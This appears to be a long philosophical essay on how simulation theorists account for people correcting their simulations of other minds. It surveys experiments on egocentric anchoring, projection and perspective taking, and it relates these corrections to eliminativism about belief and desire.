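Hana might base her correction on a generalisation she can state, such as "People who are short of money vote for lower taxes." This links a state of mind to an action, so it belongs to a theory in both senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example, "Little Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar", is harder to classify. It belongs to a theory in the wide sense because it is information about a mind, but a regularity in one boy's moods is hardly a law of psychology.

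Gordon argues that some of our generalisations come from simulation. He is confident that people tend to avoid puddles, but he hasn't observed many people near puddles, and thinks he is probably projecting his own dislike of them. He also has no rule for predicting whether a sprinter will run round a puddle on the track or through it. He imagines the sprinter's situation, including whether it is a practice run or a real race, and lets his own competing desires determine his prediction.

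This is plausible for puddles, but it can't explain how Hana learns that other people differ from her. She prefers candidate A, so projecting her own preference onto thrifty people won't show her that they prefer B. She has to learn that from what they do or what someone tells her.

Hana might instead rely on her memory of a particular person. Suppose her uncle also kept old jam jars, and she knows from years of living with him how he would vote. She could simulate Victor as she would simulate her uncle. Gordon suggests that we have ready-made sets of adjustments for familiar people, much as an actress can step into the role of Lady Macbeth or Blanche DuBois. Hana's memory of her uncle isn't a theory in the narrow sense, because it contains no causal generalisation, but it is part of one in the wide sense, because it includes information about what he thought and wanted.

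Why does Victor remind Hana of her uncle, and not of a neighbour who also keeps jam jars and votes for A? If she always compares people by how thrifty they are, and ignores their age and accent, she may be following a rule about thrift without realising it. Robins describes a way to tell whether someone tacitly knows a rule, which Evans and Davies developed for knowledge of language. One reader might pronounce "dancer" and "doctrinarian" correctly because he has memorised each word. Another might have a single internal state that makes her pronounce every initial "d" the same way, so only she tacitly knows the rule for pronouncing it.

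We could apply the same test to Hana. If a single internal state leads her to make the same adjustment for every thrifty person, she tacitly knows a generalisation, and her correction depends on a theory even in the narrow sense. If each adjustment depends on a separate memory, her correction doesn't depend on a theory in that sense. We might find out which is true by convincing her that one thrifty colleague votes for A and seeing whether she changes her predictions about the others.

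A trained habit is the best candidate for a correction without a theory. After marking Betty's work for a year, the teacher may no longer have to remind herself that Betty divides. She reads "twelve times four", thinks of Betty, and expects 3. She could have formed this habit by repeatedly predicting the wrong answer and being corrected, without stating a rule.

However, a correction can be automatic and still depend on a theory. Deonna and Nanay point out that someone may know a theory so well that she applies it almost automatically. They suggest that a person is theorising if she has a representation, perhaps unconscious, that links types of imagining to types of attribution whatever the context. If the teacher's habit works only for the kind of question she has marked, she probably has no such representation. If she also expects Betty to go wrong with floor areas and recipes, she seems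 to have learned something general about how Betty thinks. That knowledge would count as theory in the wide sense, but a habit that merely changed how the teacher calculates would not.

So people can correct for some differences without a theory in the narrow sense, and perhaps for a few without one in the wide sense. But they need practice to form a habit, and they can't remember people they have never met. Gordon expects us to need extensive corrections for people from distant cultures, and we have had least practice with them. A simulator whose target is unlike anyone she knows may have to rely on what others tell her about how such minds work. That will usually include generalisations, which are the clearest example of a theory in either sense.

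## How well do people correct for differences between themselves and others?

Hana had to find out how Victor differs from her before she could correct her simulation of him. In experiments, psychologists often just tell participants what the other person doesn't know, or how he votes. We can then see how much people correct for differences they already know about.

### Starting from oneself and stopping too soon

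Epley, Keysar and colleagues propose in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004) that people start from their own view of a situation, the anchor, and move away from it in steps. After each step they check whether the other person might plausibly see things that way, and they stop at the first plausible view.

Suppose Hana rates a film at 80 out of 100 and wants to guess Victor's rating. Everything she knows about him points to 40. If her adjustment covers only 60 per cent of the gap, her estimate is:

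> 80 − 0.6 × (80 − 40) = 56

She has moved in the right direction, but she is still 16 points too close to her own rating.

In the first of five experiments, 70 students heard messages that a man called Tom had supposedly left on an answering machine. In one message, he urged a friend to see a comedian he called hilarious. Some students had read that Tom loved the show, and others that he hated it, so the same recording seemed sincere to the first group and sarcastic to the second. Thirty students judged what Tom meant. The rest predicted how the friend, who didn't know what Tom thought of the show, would take the message.

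On a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), students who judged Tom's own meaning gave average scores of 0.61 after the unhappy stories and −0.52 after the happy ones. Those who predicted the friend's interpretation gave 0.34 and −0.27. These two predictions should have been equal, because the friend hears the same recording in either case and knows nothing about the show. The gap between the unhappy and happy stories was 1.13 for Tom's meaning and 0.61 for the friend's interpretation, so the students made a little under half of the correction needed.

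The students made this error even though they correctly assumed that the friend differed from them. The stories made it clear that the friend lacked the information, and the students evidently took this into account, but not enough.

People corrected better when they had more time or a reason to make an effort. In the second experiment, 96 students predicted whether the friend would hear sarcasm, and half of them had only three seconds to answer. The hurried students expected sarcasm 66 per cent of the time after unhappy stories and 28 per cent after happy ones. For students told to take their time, the figures were 50 and 45 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, 61 people tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimated how many people could tell them apart without being told. Their average estimate was 64.8 per cent, or 54.4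 per cent if the best estimate could win a $50 gift certificate. An earlier group of tasters who weren't told which was which had been right half the time, as they would have been by guessing.

The fourth experiment produced much larger errors. Researchers played 53 students part of a Queen song backwards. Nearly all those who had been told to listen for the words "It's fun to smoke marijuana" heard them, and none of the others did. Yet the students who had been told expected roughly half of uninformed listeners to hear the phrase. Epley and colleagues also had students nod or shake their heads while answering, on the theory that nodding makes people accept an estimate sooner. Nodding went with more egocentric answers overall, but neither group showed a significant effect on its own, so this is weak evidence that people adjust in steps.

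The last experiment gives better evidence about why people stop too soon. Some of the 78 students estimated the percentage of readers who would take an ambiguous email from Tom as sincere, while others gave the highest and lowest percentages they found plausible. After unhappy stories, the average estimate was 61 per cent, and the plausible range was 59 to 73. After happy stories, the estimate was 78 per cent and the range was 64 to 78. Both estimates were at or near the end of the range closest to the students' own reading of the email. If the students had averaged their own view with what they knew about the readers, we would expect estimates nearer the middle.

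These results fit simulation with correction, but they don't fit Goldman's description of it very well. Goldman's simulator quarantines what the target doesn't know and then runs her own decision process. Epley's participants seem to have used their own knowledge at first and then tried to reduce its effect on their answers. Other work that Epley and colleagues cite supports this order. In one study, participants followed instructions from someone who could see only some of the objects in front of them. Before they found the right object, most looked at objects that only they could see, and some reached for them.

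A theory-theorist can explain much of this too, because she also needs the default that others share her beliefs, and looking for exceptions takes time. So these experiments are good evidence that people start from themselves, but we can't tell from them whether people then reach an answer by running a process off-line or by consulting stored information.

### What slow answers can tell us

If people judge others by starting from their own answer and adjusting in steps, they should take longer to reach answers further from their own. Tamir and Mitchell, in *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences* (2013), tested this in three studies by asking participants for their own attitudes and those of a similar or dissimilar person. Participants took longer to give answers further from their own, but only when the other person was similar to them. Wang, Simpson and Todd, in *Egocentric anchoring-and-adjustment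 underlies social inferences about known others* (2023), concluded from eight experiments that people also adjust from their own answers when judging people they know.

The most recent replication is Rodríguez Aramendía and Kaplan (2026), *The emergence of egocentric biases when comparing others*. The researchers asked 118 people to rate how likely they themselves, two fictional individuals, city dwellers and villagers were to do everyday things, such as eating spicy food or cycling to work. The longer participants took to rate someone else, the further that rating tended to be from their rating of themselves. The researchers had found the same pattern in an earlier brain-imaging study, *Social knowledge about others is anchored to self-knowledge in the hippocampal formation*.

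Another possible explanation is that people may be slow when they are unsure, and an unsure guess is likely to be near the middle of the scale. Someone who loves spicy food would then give slow answers far from her own without having adjusted anything. This could have happened in Rodríguez Aramendía and Kaplan's study, because they removed the 30 activities on which each participant's own rating was closest to his or her average. For many of the remaining activities, an unsure guess about someone else would have been far from the participant's own rating.

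A later part of the same experiment avoids this problem. Participants learned that a stranger did something more or less often than, say, one of the fictional individuals. They used a fixed rule to calculate the stranger's rating, then judged which of two other ratings it was closer to. They could do this by arithmetic, and their own preferences were irrelevant. They still made more mistakes when the stranger's rating was close to their own. The effect was small, but it is hard to explain if they were only applying the rule to the given numbers.

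When people judge a stranger, they can start from someone else they know instead of from themselves. In *We Readily Anchor Upon Others*, participants answered questions about themselves, someone close to them, and a stranger who resembled that person. Their response times suggested that they judged the stranger by adjusting from the person they knew, as Hana might from her uncle. Since memories of a known person count as theory in the wide sense, this finding supports the claim that people correct for differences, but it doesn't favor simulation over theory.

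### Do people stop projecting when the other person seems different?

Psychologists use the term "projection" for attributing one's own attitudes or feelings to someone else. In 2004, the psychologist Daniel Ames proposed that people project onto those who seem similar to them and rely on stereotypes for those who don't. In one of his studies, college students projected their preferences, such as whether they wanted body piercings, onto students at their own university but not onto students elsewhere. If he was right, people would use simulation for similar people and theory for the rest, much as a hybrid theorist might expect.

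The evidence for such a clean switch is mixed. *Strategies for the inference of mental states* (Ishii and Takezawa, 2017) repeated Ames's work in four studies and found that participants projected regardless of how similar the other person seemed. But *Disentangling the effects of similarity, familiarity, and liking on social inference strategies* (Sened, Phan and colleagues, 2025) found some of the pattern Ames described. Across four studies, 1,136 participants judged the beliefs and preferences of celebrities, invented characters and acquaintances. They relied more on self-knowledge when they felt similar to the person, and more on stereotypes when they didn't. They used both more when they liked the person, and when they were more familiar with the person, they made more use of what they knew about that particular individual.

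Sened and colleagues' results don't require a switch, because people can use several sources at once and give each more or less weight. The balance may also depend on what people are thinking about. Ames, Mor and Toma report in *The double-edge of similarity and difference mindsets* that looking for differences makes people stereotype more and project less when they are thinking about themselves, but has the opposite effect when they are thinking about the other person's group. Together, the studies support a hybrid account, but not one in which people use simulation for those who are similar to them and theory for those who are not.

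Even when people project less onto those who seem different, they may be wrong to do so. In *Simulation* (2020), Woo and Mitchell asked 193 participants how well 100 statements, such as "enjoy singing in the shower", applied to themselves and to two other people, one from their own group and one from another. The groups were liberals and conservatives in the first study, and people born on odd-numbered and even-numbered days in the second. In the third, the researchers assigned people to groups at random but told them that the assignment was based on a personality test.

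The groups hardly differed. Liberals and conservatives gave significantly different answers to 8 of the 100 statements, the birthday groups to 4, and the random groups to none, when chance alone would produce about five. But in all three studies, the more similar participants felt to someone, the more closely their ratings of that person followed their own answers. Their ratings were also more accurate for people they felt similar to, judged against the average answers of those people's groups. Participants who felt different from someone would have been more accurate if they hadn't corrected for the difference.

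Some participants did have reason to correct, because their own attitudes were unusual. Someone who hates ice cream, for example, shouldn't expect others to hate it, even in her own group. Woo and Mitchell found little sign that people allowed for this. When participants' attitudes were unusual, they generally projected them onto similar people as strongly as common ones, and made larger errors as a result. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis and advise caution about it. If the result holds up, people decide how much to project based on how similar others feel to them, when they would do better to ask whether their own view is common.

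### Cold and thirst

Attitudes could plausibly vary with a person's politics, but it would be stranger if bodily feelings did. Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth published two experiments on bodily feelings in *More Than Skin Deep* and described the results at length in *Polar Opposites* (The Jury Expert, 2012).

In the first experiment, an experimenter approached 120 students in Michigan in January, half of them in a warm library and half at a bus stop outside it. They read about a hiker who was lost in winter without food, water or extra clothes. Some students read that the hiker was a left-wing Democrat, and others that the hiker was a right-wing Republican. In the second experiment, 141 students ate salty snacks, with or without water, and read the same story. The table gives the percentage of each group who thought the most unpleasant thing for the hiker was cold (first experiment) or thirst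 (second experiment).

| Participants' state | Hiker with similar politics | Hiker with opposing politics |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors in the cold | 94% | 55% |
| Indoors | 57% | 63% |
| Thirsty | 71% | 37% |
| Not thirsty | 20% | 26% |

Students who were cold or thirsty attributed more of that feeling to a hiker who shared their politics, but their own state made little or no difference to how cold or thirsty they thought a political opponent was. A small follow-up with 62 students found something similar for hunger. Before lunch, University of Michigan students wanted to spend about 19 per cent of their university's budget on food, compared with 11 per cent after lunch. For Ohio State, a rival university, they said about 11 per cent whether they had eaten or not.

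The results for similar hikers support simulation. If students had relied on a theory about lost hikers, they should have made the same judgments at a cold bus stop as in a library, because their own temperature has nothing to do with how cold the hiker is. If they imagined being the hiker, the cold they really felt could easily have affected their judgments.

The reason they treated opponents differently is less obvious. O'Brien and Ellsworth argue that no stereotype would explain it, since nobody thinks that Republicans or Democrats feel the cold less. If so, the students seem to have set aside their own feelings because the hiker was "not like me", without any view about how he differed from them in this respect. Frank Jackson thought that simulators must assume that other people resemble them. These students apparently assumed, vaguely, that the hiker did not, which was closer to a general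 attitude than to a theory of how minds vary.

O'Brien and Ellsworth take these findings as evidence that people have limited empathy for those who disagree with them. I̶n̶d̶e̶e̶d̶

The results can also be read as showing that the cold students avoided an egocentric error when they didn't project their own coldness onto a political opponent. Students indoors rated the hiker's coldness at 5.5 out of 10 if he shared their politics and 5.7 if he didn't, so they showed no less sympathy for an opponent. Only the cold students rated the two hikers differently, and their ratings of the opponent matched those of the warm students.

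### Less egocentric but no more accurate

Many people think the best way to understand someone is to put themselves in that person's place. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described eight tests of mindreading to 336 people. Some involved reading emotions from faces or postures, and others predicting a partner's taste in films or jokes. About two-thirds of the people expected test-takers to do better if they tried to adopt the other person's perspective.

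There was no consistent evidence across 25 experiments that trying to take another person's perspective helps people judge that person's views more accurately. Participants who tried it were less egocentric and sometimes more confident, but if anything slightly less accurate. In a final experiment, people became more accurate when they learned the other person's views by talking to them, but not when they only imagined that person's perspective.

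Someone can become less egocentric without becoming more accurate. Suppose Hana rates the film at 80 and corrects her estimate of Victor's rating to 56. If he really gives it 40, the correction reduces her error from 40 points to 16. But if he gives it 75, the correction increases her error from 5 points to 19. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better by projecting their own completely. They also point out that researchers often choose topics on which they already know that people disagree, where almost any move away from one's own view will help. The Coke and Pepsi experiment used such a topic.

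These results are awkward for Gordon's view that people correct for differences by impersonating others. Participants were told to put themselves in the other person's shoes "as if you were that person", much as Gordon's actor does. Impersonation changed their answers but didn't help them work out which changes to make. The experiments support a hybrid account in which the simulator has to get her assumptions about differences from a source other than simulation, preferably by asking the other person. They don't show that simulation is useless, since participants who received no such instruction may have been simulating anyway. They also don't favour a general theory of minds, because participants were helped by information about one particular person.

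### Knowing how minds vary

When we can't ask, we may still know something about the kind of person we are dealing with. Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019), in *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds, not mental states*, propose that people store this knowledge in a "mind-space". They took the idea from face research, where psychologists suppose that we represent each face as a point in a space whose dimensions are the ways faces vary. The dimensions of mind-space are ways minds vary, such as intelligence or personality traits.

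On this proposal, a mindreader first locates the target in the space, then infers what a mind of that sort would think or feel in the circumstances. Suppose Victor turns down a meal with his colleagues. If Hana thinks he is very shy, she may infer that he dreads the conversation. If she thinks he is sociable but careful with money, she may infer that he dreads the bill. She can go wrong by misjudging how shy he is or by misunderstanding what shy people tend to feel. Someone who has met only a narrow range of people is likely to make both mistakes about people outside that range.

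If the proposal is right, people who judge personality well should also judge mental states well. Long and colleagues tested this in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds in mental state inference* (2022). They showed 55 adults videos of mock job interviews and compared the adults' judgements with the interviewees' own reports of their personalities and mental states. Adults who judged the relevant traits more accurately tended to judge the mental states more accurately too. Lin (2023) found that when participants thought two people had similar traits, they also expected the two to experience various mental states about as often as each other. This held for people in videos and for people the participants knew.

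These are correlations, and a generally perceptive or attentive person might do well at both tasks without using one to help with the other. But if the proposal is right, people rely on generalisations about how traits go together and what they lead people to feel. Such generalisations are a theory even in the narrow sense, and they resemble the lay psychology that Saxe thinks people could build from observation, inference and instruction. They need not replace simulation, since Hana could use her knowledge of shy people to choose pretend inputs and then use those inputs to imagine the evening.

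### Autistic and non-autistic people reading each other

Autistic people often differ from others in how they communicate and in how they experience sounds, lights and social situations. A non-autistic person trying to simulate an autistic person's mind may not know which of these differences matter, or may be unable to reproduce them in imagination. Psychologists long attributed misunderstandings between the two groups to poor mindreading by autistic people. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton argued that each group has difficulty understanding the other, and called this the double empathy problem.

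Edey and colleagues found some support for him in *Interaction takes two* (2016). They asked autistic and non-autistic adults to make short animations of two triangles acting out mental states, and then had both groups say what the animations showed. Non-autistic viewers were worse at interpreting animations made by autistic people than those made by other non-autistic people, as we would expect if viewers used their own way of moving as a model. But autistic viewers were no better with animations made by autistic people than with the others, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. Autistic adults usually have a lot of practice dealing with non-autistic people, and perhaps what they had learned made up for the lack of resemblance. The mind-space proposal would predict this, though the experiment didn't test it.

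Studies of conversation have produced conflicting results. In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Crompton and colleagues had 72 adults pass a story along chains of eight people. Chains of only autistic people preserved as much of the story as chains of only non-autistic people, but mixed chains lost more. This suggested that people communicate best with people like themselves.

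*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton et al., 2025), a much larger study with 311 adults, did not find this difference. Autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains passed on the story equally well. Non-autistic people still preferred interacting with other non-autistic people, and autistic people preferred learning from other autistic people.

The larger study makes it doubtful that a mismatch of this kind generally prevents people from communicating. It is weaker evidence about mindreading, because someone can repeat a story accurately without knowing what the teller was thinking or feeling. A listener who is unsure what the speaker means can also ask, which the people watching the triangles could not do.

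## Can a correction be proved false, and would that count against belief and desire?

When Woo and Mitchell's participants felt different from someone, they corrected for differences that hardly existed, and their ratings became less accurate. So psychologists can show that an assumption about how two people differ is false. Eliminativists need to show much more, because they want to conclude that nobody has beliefs or desires. Simulation theorists hoped to block the eliminativist argument at the start by denying that mindreaders use a theory, but that reply has a weakness unrelated to corrections.

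### Two meanings of "folk psychology"

Stich and Ravenscroft point out that "folk psychology" can mean either whatever in the mindreader's head produces her predictions and explanations (the internal reading) or the theory implicit in what people say about minds (the external reading). In one of their examples, almost everyone agrees when asked that someone who believes that all scorpions are poisonous, and comes to believe that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically come to believe that Henry's pet is poisonous. The philosopher David Lewis called such generalisations platitudes. External folk psychology is either the collection of platitudes or a tidier theory from which they follow.

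Linguists disagree in a similar way about grammar. Some ask only that a grammar of English yield the judgements that speakers make about sentences. Others also expect it to describe the rules in speakers' heads that produce those judgements. A grammar could meet the first standard even if no speaker had it in her head.

If simulation theory is true, there is no folk psychology in the internal sense. But simulation theorists don't deny that people accept the platitude about scorpions, or that someone could build a theory from such platitudes. That theory might be seriously mistaken. Stich and Ravenscroft conclude that eliminativists can still make their argument if simulation theory is true, as long as they direct it at external folk psychology.

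They are right, but the move creates two problems for eliminativists. There may be several equally simple ways to organise the platitudes into a theory, each with its own underlying concepts, so eliminativists may have no single theory to reject. The theory may also have nothing to do with how people predict behaviour. This second problem affects defenders of folk psychology too, who often argue that it must be roughly true because it predicts so well. If simulation produces the predictions, their success is no evidence for the platitudes. In his survey *Folk Psychology*, Adam Morton observes that we may be right about what someone will do and wrong about why. He cites research suggesting that people are often completely wrong about the reasons for their own choices.

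A theory closer to the simulation itself may also be open to disproof. In *Simulation and Self-knowledge*, Carruthers accepts that simulation may explain how we attribute beliefs to others, but argues that our notion of belief comes largely from its place in a folk theory. If so, Hana may need no theory to work out what Victor will conclude, but she uses one when she calls his conclusion a belief. Goldman would answer that she recognises beliefs by introspection.

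### How a false theory could mean that there are no beliefs

Eliminativists with a false theory to attack still have to show that the states it posits don't exist. Lewis's account of mental terms offers a way to do this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) sets out. We join all the platitudes into one long sentence, T, and replace "belief", "desire" and the other mental terms with variables. We then claim that exactly one set of states fits the result:

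> ∃!(x₁, …, xₙ) T(x₁, …, xₙ)

If the claim is true, "belief" names whichever state fills the place where the word used to be. If no state fits, "belief" names nothing, and there are no beliefs. Lewis requires the states to fit only most of the platitudes, so beliefs could still exist if a few platitudes were false.

Many philosophers of language reject this account. Following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, they separate what a term means from the theory in which people use it. On their view, people could be badly wrong about beliefs and still be talking about something real. The eliminativist's argument therefore works only if many of the platitudes are false and a disputed view of meaning is correct.

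### Could corrections be rules instead of claims?

A hybrid theorist might still hope to protect internal folk psychology, even though mindreaders need information to make corrections. Stich and Ravenscroft describe one way this could work. They borrow a picture from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a little man in the head ties our shoes by following a book of instructions, one of which is to take the left end of the lace in the left hand. For some tasks he might also need a book of statements. To solve physics problems, he might use one book that states the laws and another that explains how to apply them.

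If the mindreader's system consists entirely of rules, internal folk psychology can't be a false theory, because rules are instructions, which can work well or badly but can't be true or false. The same holds if the system is a neural network and there is no single well-motivated way to translate what it stores into sentences. Eliminativists who choose the internal reading are assuming that neither is the case.

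Corrections could take the form of rules. In a comment on Spaulding's *Model Theory*, a reader suggested that knowing that a group of people like pasta might be a stored instruction to simulate liking pasta when simulating them. Knowing someone's reputation for aggression might be an instruction to increase any simulated anger. Morton proposes that people have a "how-to manual" for simulation, containing rough generalisations about which simulations work in which conditions and tricks that work only for particular individuals. He calls it a manual because its contents are too scattered to be a theory, though he thinks it contains a lot of information.

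On this approach, the teacher who corrects for Betty may be following the instruction "divide" without having stored any claim about Betty. But Stich and Ravenscroft add in a footnote that rules, or the concepts in them, may presuppose claims that could be false, and that eliminativists might attack those claims instead. They admit that the idea of presupposition needs clarifying, but the shoelace example makes it clear enough. The instructions are useless for slip-on shoes because they presuppose laces. Similarly, "divide" is a good instruction only if Betty divides. If she has since learned to multiply, the teacher will go wrong exactly as she would if she had stored a false sentence.

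So turning difference assumptions into rules protects them from falsity only in a technical sense. The concepts in the rules matter more to eliminativists. "Divide" doesn't mention a mental state, and neither does Gordon's correction of leaving a puddle out of the simulation. But "give Victor a strong desire for lower taxes" makes sense only if there are desires.

### Barker's guarantee

Barker worried about a gloomier possibility than eliminativism, that folk psychology is false and we are stuck with it. If it is an innate theory, evolution had to make it workable but not necessarily true. Our intuitive physics gives some reason for concern. People tend to think that motion requires a force, when only a change of motion does. Schools have taught the correct principle for centuries, but this has had little effect on how most people think about motion.

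Barker argues that simulation would remove this danger. A simulator predicts as if she had stored principles about minds, such as that people look for things where they believe them to be, and Barker calls these principles her operative theory. When his program ProtoThinker reasons off-line from Brown's beliefs about Smith and bankers, it in effect follows the principle that people with those beliefs tend to draw the same conclusions, though Barker gave it no principle about believers. He concludes that a simulator's operative theory of other humans can't be radically wrong, because it reflects the workings of a human mind.

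This is a good argument about the parts of a simulation that the simulator leaves uncorrected. It doesn't cover the corrections, because people make them where they think the other mind works differently or starts from different states. The way the teacher multiplies doesn't guarantee anything about how Betty does. Barker himself says that experienced mindreaders supplement simulation with many learned principles, and those could be false. The operative theory can also be wrong in places even when no correction is necessary, as it was for the people who mispriced their mugs, if they were simulating.

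The guarantee does not show that anyone has beliefs, either. If the eliminativists are right and human brains contain no beliefs, any two brains would still work in much the same way, so one could still serve as a model of another. Simulators would predict one another as well as they do now, and would be mistaken only in calling the results beliefs. Barker comes close to granting this when he says that eliminativists could accept his view that reliable prediction requires us to replicate other people's inferences, though they would probably word it differently. He has shown only that if the simulator has beliefs, so does anyone whose mind works like hers.

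### What does a failed prediction show?

Suppose that Hana settles on a way to simulate Victor. She assumes that he cares more about taxes than she does, gives him the belief that candidate B will cut them, and runs her own decision process. She predicts that he will vote for B, but he votes for A. Let P be the claim that his decision process works like hers, I the claim that her other inputs match his beliefs and desires, D her difference assumption, and E the vote she predicted. Then:

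> If P and I and D, then E.
> Not E.
> Therefore not P, or not I, or not D.

The argument depends on the assumptions that Hana's process works the same way off-line as on-line and that nothing interfered, such as a confusing ballot paper. Even with these assumptions, she can't tell from the argument which of the three claims is false.

She needs separate evidence for that. She can test I by asking Victor what he expects B to do about taxes, and D by finding out how he voted in a local referendum on a tax rise. To test P, she can predict other decisions of his for which she has no reason to make a correction. If he expects B to cut taxes and has opposed every tax rise, she should begin to suspect that he gets from beliefs and desires to decisions differently than she does. None of these tests is conclusive. For instance, his answer about B is evidence of what he believes only if he is being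 honest.

A successful prediction can be just as hard to interpret. The teacher was right about Dan because his two mistakes cancelled out, and Victor might vote for B because he and B were at school together.

Hana could also keep her general picture of Victor by blaming every failed prediction on the inputs. Whatever he does, she can find some beliefs and desires that make sense of it, as we could with the stranger in the restaurant. Perhaps he didn't trust B's promise, or he cares even more about schools. Each repair replaces one belief or desire with another, so failed predictions alone will never force her to conclude that he has none. This protects belief and desire from refutation but is no evidence for them, because an attribution she adjusts after every vote hasn't passed any test. For a fair test, she would have to choose the inputs in advance and use the same ones to predict his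 vote, what he says about it, and what he does next.

### Which discoveries would support eliminativism?

If Hana does find the fault, its importance depends on what kind of mistake she made. She may learn simply that Victor doesn't care much about taxes. In that case, she was wrong about which desires one person has, and she will correct the mistake by attributing other desires to him. A mistake of this kind gives eliminativists no support.

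She may instead discover that a generalisation is false. Perhaps she expected Victor to care about taxes because he is short of money, but people who are short of money are no keener on tax cuts than anyone else. This mistake could spoil many of her predictions. The generalisation is a theory even in the narrow sense, so she can't excuse the mistake by saying that she was only simulating. But it is a theory about people who are short of money, and she can abandon it without changing her mind about what a desire is. Lewis counted as platitudes only what everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, and this claim isn't common knowledge of that kind.

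Mistakes about people in general are more serious. Morton lists several that psychologists have found: we expect people to repeat their past behaviour more than they do, underestimate how much social situations affect their opinions, and overestimate how well they remember the details of events. He concludes that folk psychology is a mixture of true and false beliefs, and that we often derive the true ones from the false ones. But the psychologists described these mistakes in terms of opinions, expectations and memories, so their findings improve our account of such states instead of showing that they don't exist. Eliminativists would need similar evidence against most platitudes like the one about scorpions.

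Hana could also be wrong because Victor had no state of the kind she gave him in pretence. Suppose he voted as he always does, out of habit, and no desire about taxes or anything else at stake in the election played a part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers argues in *Explaining Our Actions* (2025) that the standard belief–desire model deals badly with habits, fast skilled actions and many responses driven by feeling. If he is right, people often explain actions by beliefs and desires that didn't cause them. That claim is much weaker than eliminativism, since a man who votes out of habit may still have many desires about other things.

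Eliminativists would have direct support only if a target turned out to have no beliefs or desires at all, and even then the conclusion might not extend to other targets. Someone who simulates a wasp as wanting revenge, and then learns that wasps don't want anything, should stop attributing desires to wasps. But she has no reason to doubt her own desires, because she has learned that wasps are less like her than she thought. The same would be true of any target whose mind, if it has one, works very differently from hers, perhaps including an AI system.

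If neuroscientists instead established that Victor, an ordinary man, had no beliefs or desires, Hana couldn't treat this as one more difference between them. Barker's argument depends on human minds working alike, so we can also run it in reverse. If Victor has no beliefs or desires, and Hana's mind works like his, then she has none either. The similarity that makes simulation reliable among humans would let us extend the discovery from Victor to all other humans.

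### Does folk psychology make claims at all?

It isn't obvious what neuroscientists would have to find to show that Victor had no beliefs. That depends on how much we claim about his brain when we say that he believes something. According to *Folk Psychology as a Model* (Godfrey-Smith, 2005), we may be claiming a great deal or almost nothing.

He compares folk psychology to the models that scientists use. Biologists study natural selection with a family of models that describe imaginary, simplified populations. Two biologists may apply the same model to the same real population but differ in what Godfrey-Smith calls their construals, which are their views of how the model represents the population. One may want only correct predictions, while the other thinks that each part of the model corresponds to something real. Only the biologists make claims about the population, and they do so when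 they apply the model.

Godfrey-Smith suggests that everyday mindreading may be a skill in using a model whose parts include perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions. A driver who wonders whether the man ahead wants to turn left cares only about where the car will go. Jurors who ask whether a defendant feared for his life when he fired want to know what was happening inside him. Both use the same model, but the jurors construe it much more strongly. Godfrey-Smith answers "Nothing" when he asks what folk psychology itself is committed to.

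The philosopher Heidi Maibom had proposed in 2003 that folk psychology is a model. She wanted to explain how people can know folk psychology in the ordinary way without being able to state useful generalisations. Godfrey-Smith agrees with her on this, but he is mainly interested in how loosely a model may resemble its target. Spaulding classes both proposals as versions of theory-theory.

Godfrey-Smith also describes a mixed version that would suit a hybrid theorist. Someone may know which beliefs and desires to include in a model of another person but have no general principle about how these will interact. She can then run her own reasoning off-line to find out. Mira could build a model of Leo in this way, using what she knows about him to set how many moves ahead he looks and her own chess thinking to supply the moves.

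On this view, a correction is a change to the model that makes it fit the target better or worse. But once Hana uses her model to say something about Victor, she can be wrong. If she says only that he will vote as someone worried about taxes would, she is wrong if he votes for A. If she says that worry about taxes will make him vote for B, she may be wrong even if he does. So the model view still allows corrections to be false, but it applies truth and falsity to the particular claims people make with folk psychology rather than to folk psychology as a whole.

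Godfrey-Smith thinks this shows that it is a mistake to ask whether cognitive science will vindicate or undermine folk psychology. Scientists take what they want from old models and leave the rest. For example, the philosopher Kim Sterelny, in writing about the evolution of desire, keeps the contrast between states that register how things are and states that represent what an animal wants, but ignores most of the other things we ordinarily associate with desires. Whether later scientists keep using the word "desire" may depend on how much they want to emphasise continuity with the old model.

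This is a plausible account of how beliefs and desires could gradually drop out of a science without anyone discovering that they don't exist. It is less convincing about the jurors. If nothing in people resembles fear, then it is false that the defendant fired because he feared for his life, and drivers' looser use of the model doesn't change that. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar pointed out to Godfrey-Smith that folk psychology could have many uses even if statements about beliefs have definite truth conditions. Godfrey-Smith accepts that this is possible. If those truth conditions were demanding, eliminativists would again have a definite claim to dispute.

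A weak construal is much safer from refutation. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, defends a "minimalist" construal that is compatible with even the most radical developments in cognitive science. But the less we say about someone's brain when we attribute a belief to him, the harder it is to discover that anything lacks beliefs. Someone who construes the model purely as a device for predicting behaviour will find it hard to deny that a wasp or a political party has desires, if attributing desires to it gives good predictions.

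### What simulation theory would let us eliminate

Thomas's *Attitude and image, or, what will simulation theory let us eliminate?* argues that the relation between simulation theory and eliminativism is more complicated than Stich and Ravenscroft suggested. Thomas divides eliminativism, especially Churchland's version, into two claims. The first is that propositional attitudes, such as believing that the shop is open, are not fundamental to human cognition. The second, which is far more ambitious, is that science will eventually let us do without mental notions altogether. Thomas thinks Gordon's simulation theory supports the first claim, because it doesn't need to posit propositional attitudes as inner items, but conflicts with the second, because it relies on pretending, taking perspectives and, above all, imagining, which are also mental.

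Gordon's corrections for ignorance fit this description well, because leaving a puddle out of a simulation attributes no belief to the man who walks into it. Hana's correction for Victor does attribute an attitude, because she assumes that he cares more about taxes than she does. If people need such assumptions whenever they simulate someone who wants different things, then Gordon's theory lends eliminativists less support than Thomas thinks, because the corrections themselves attribute propositional attitudes.

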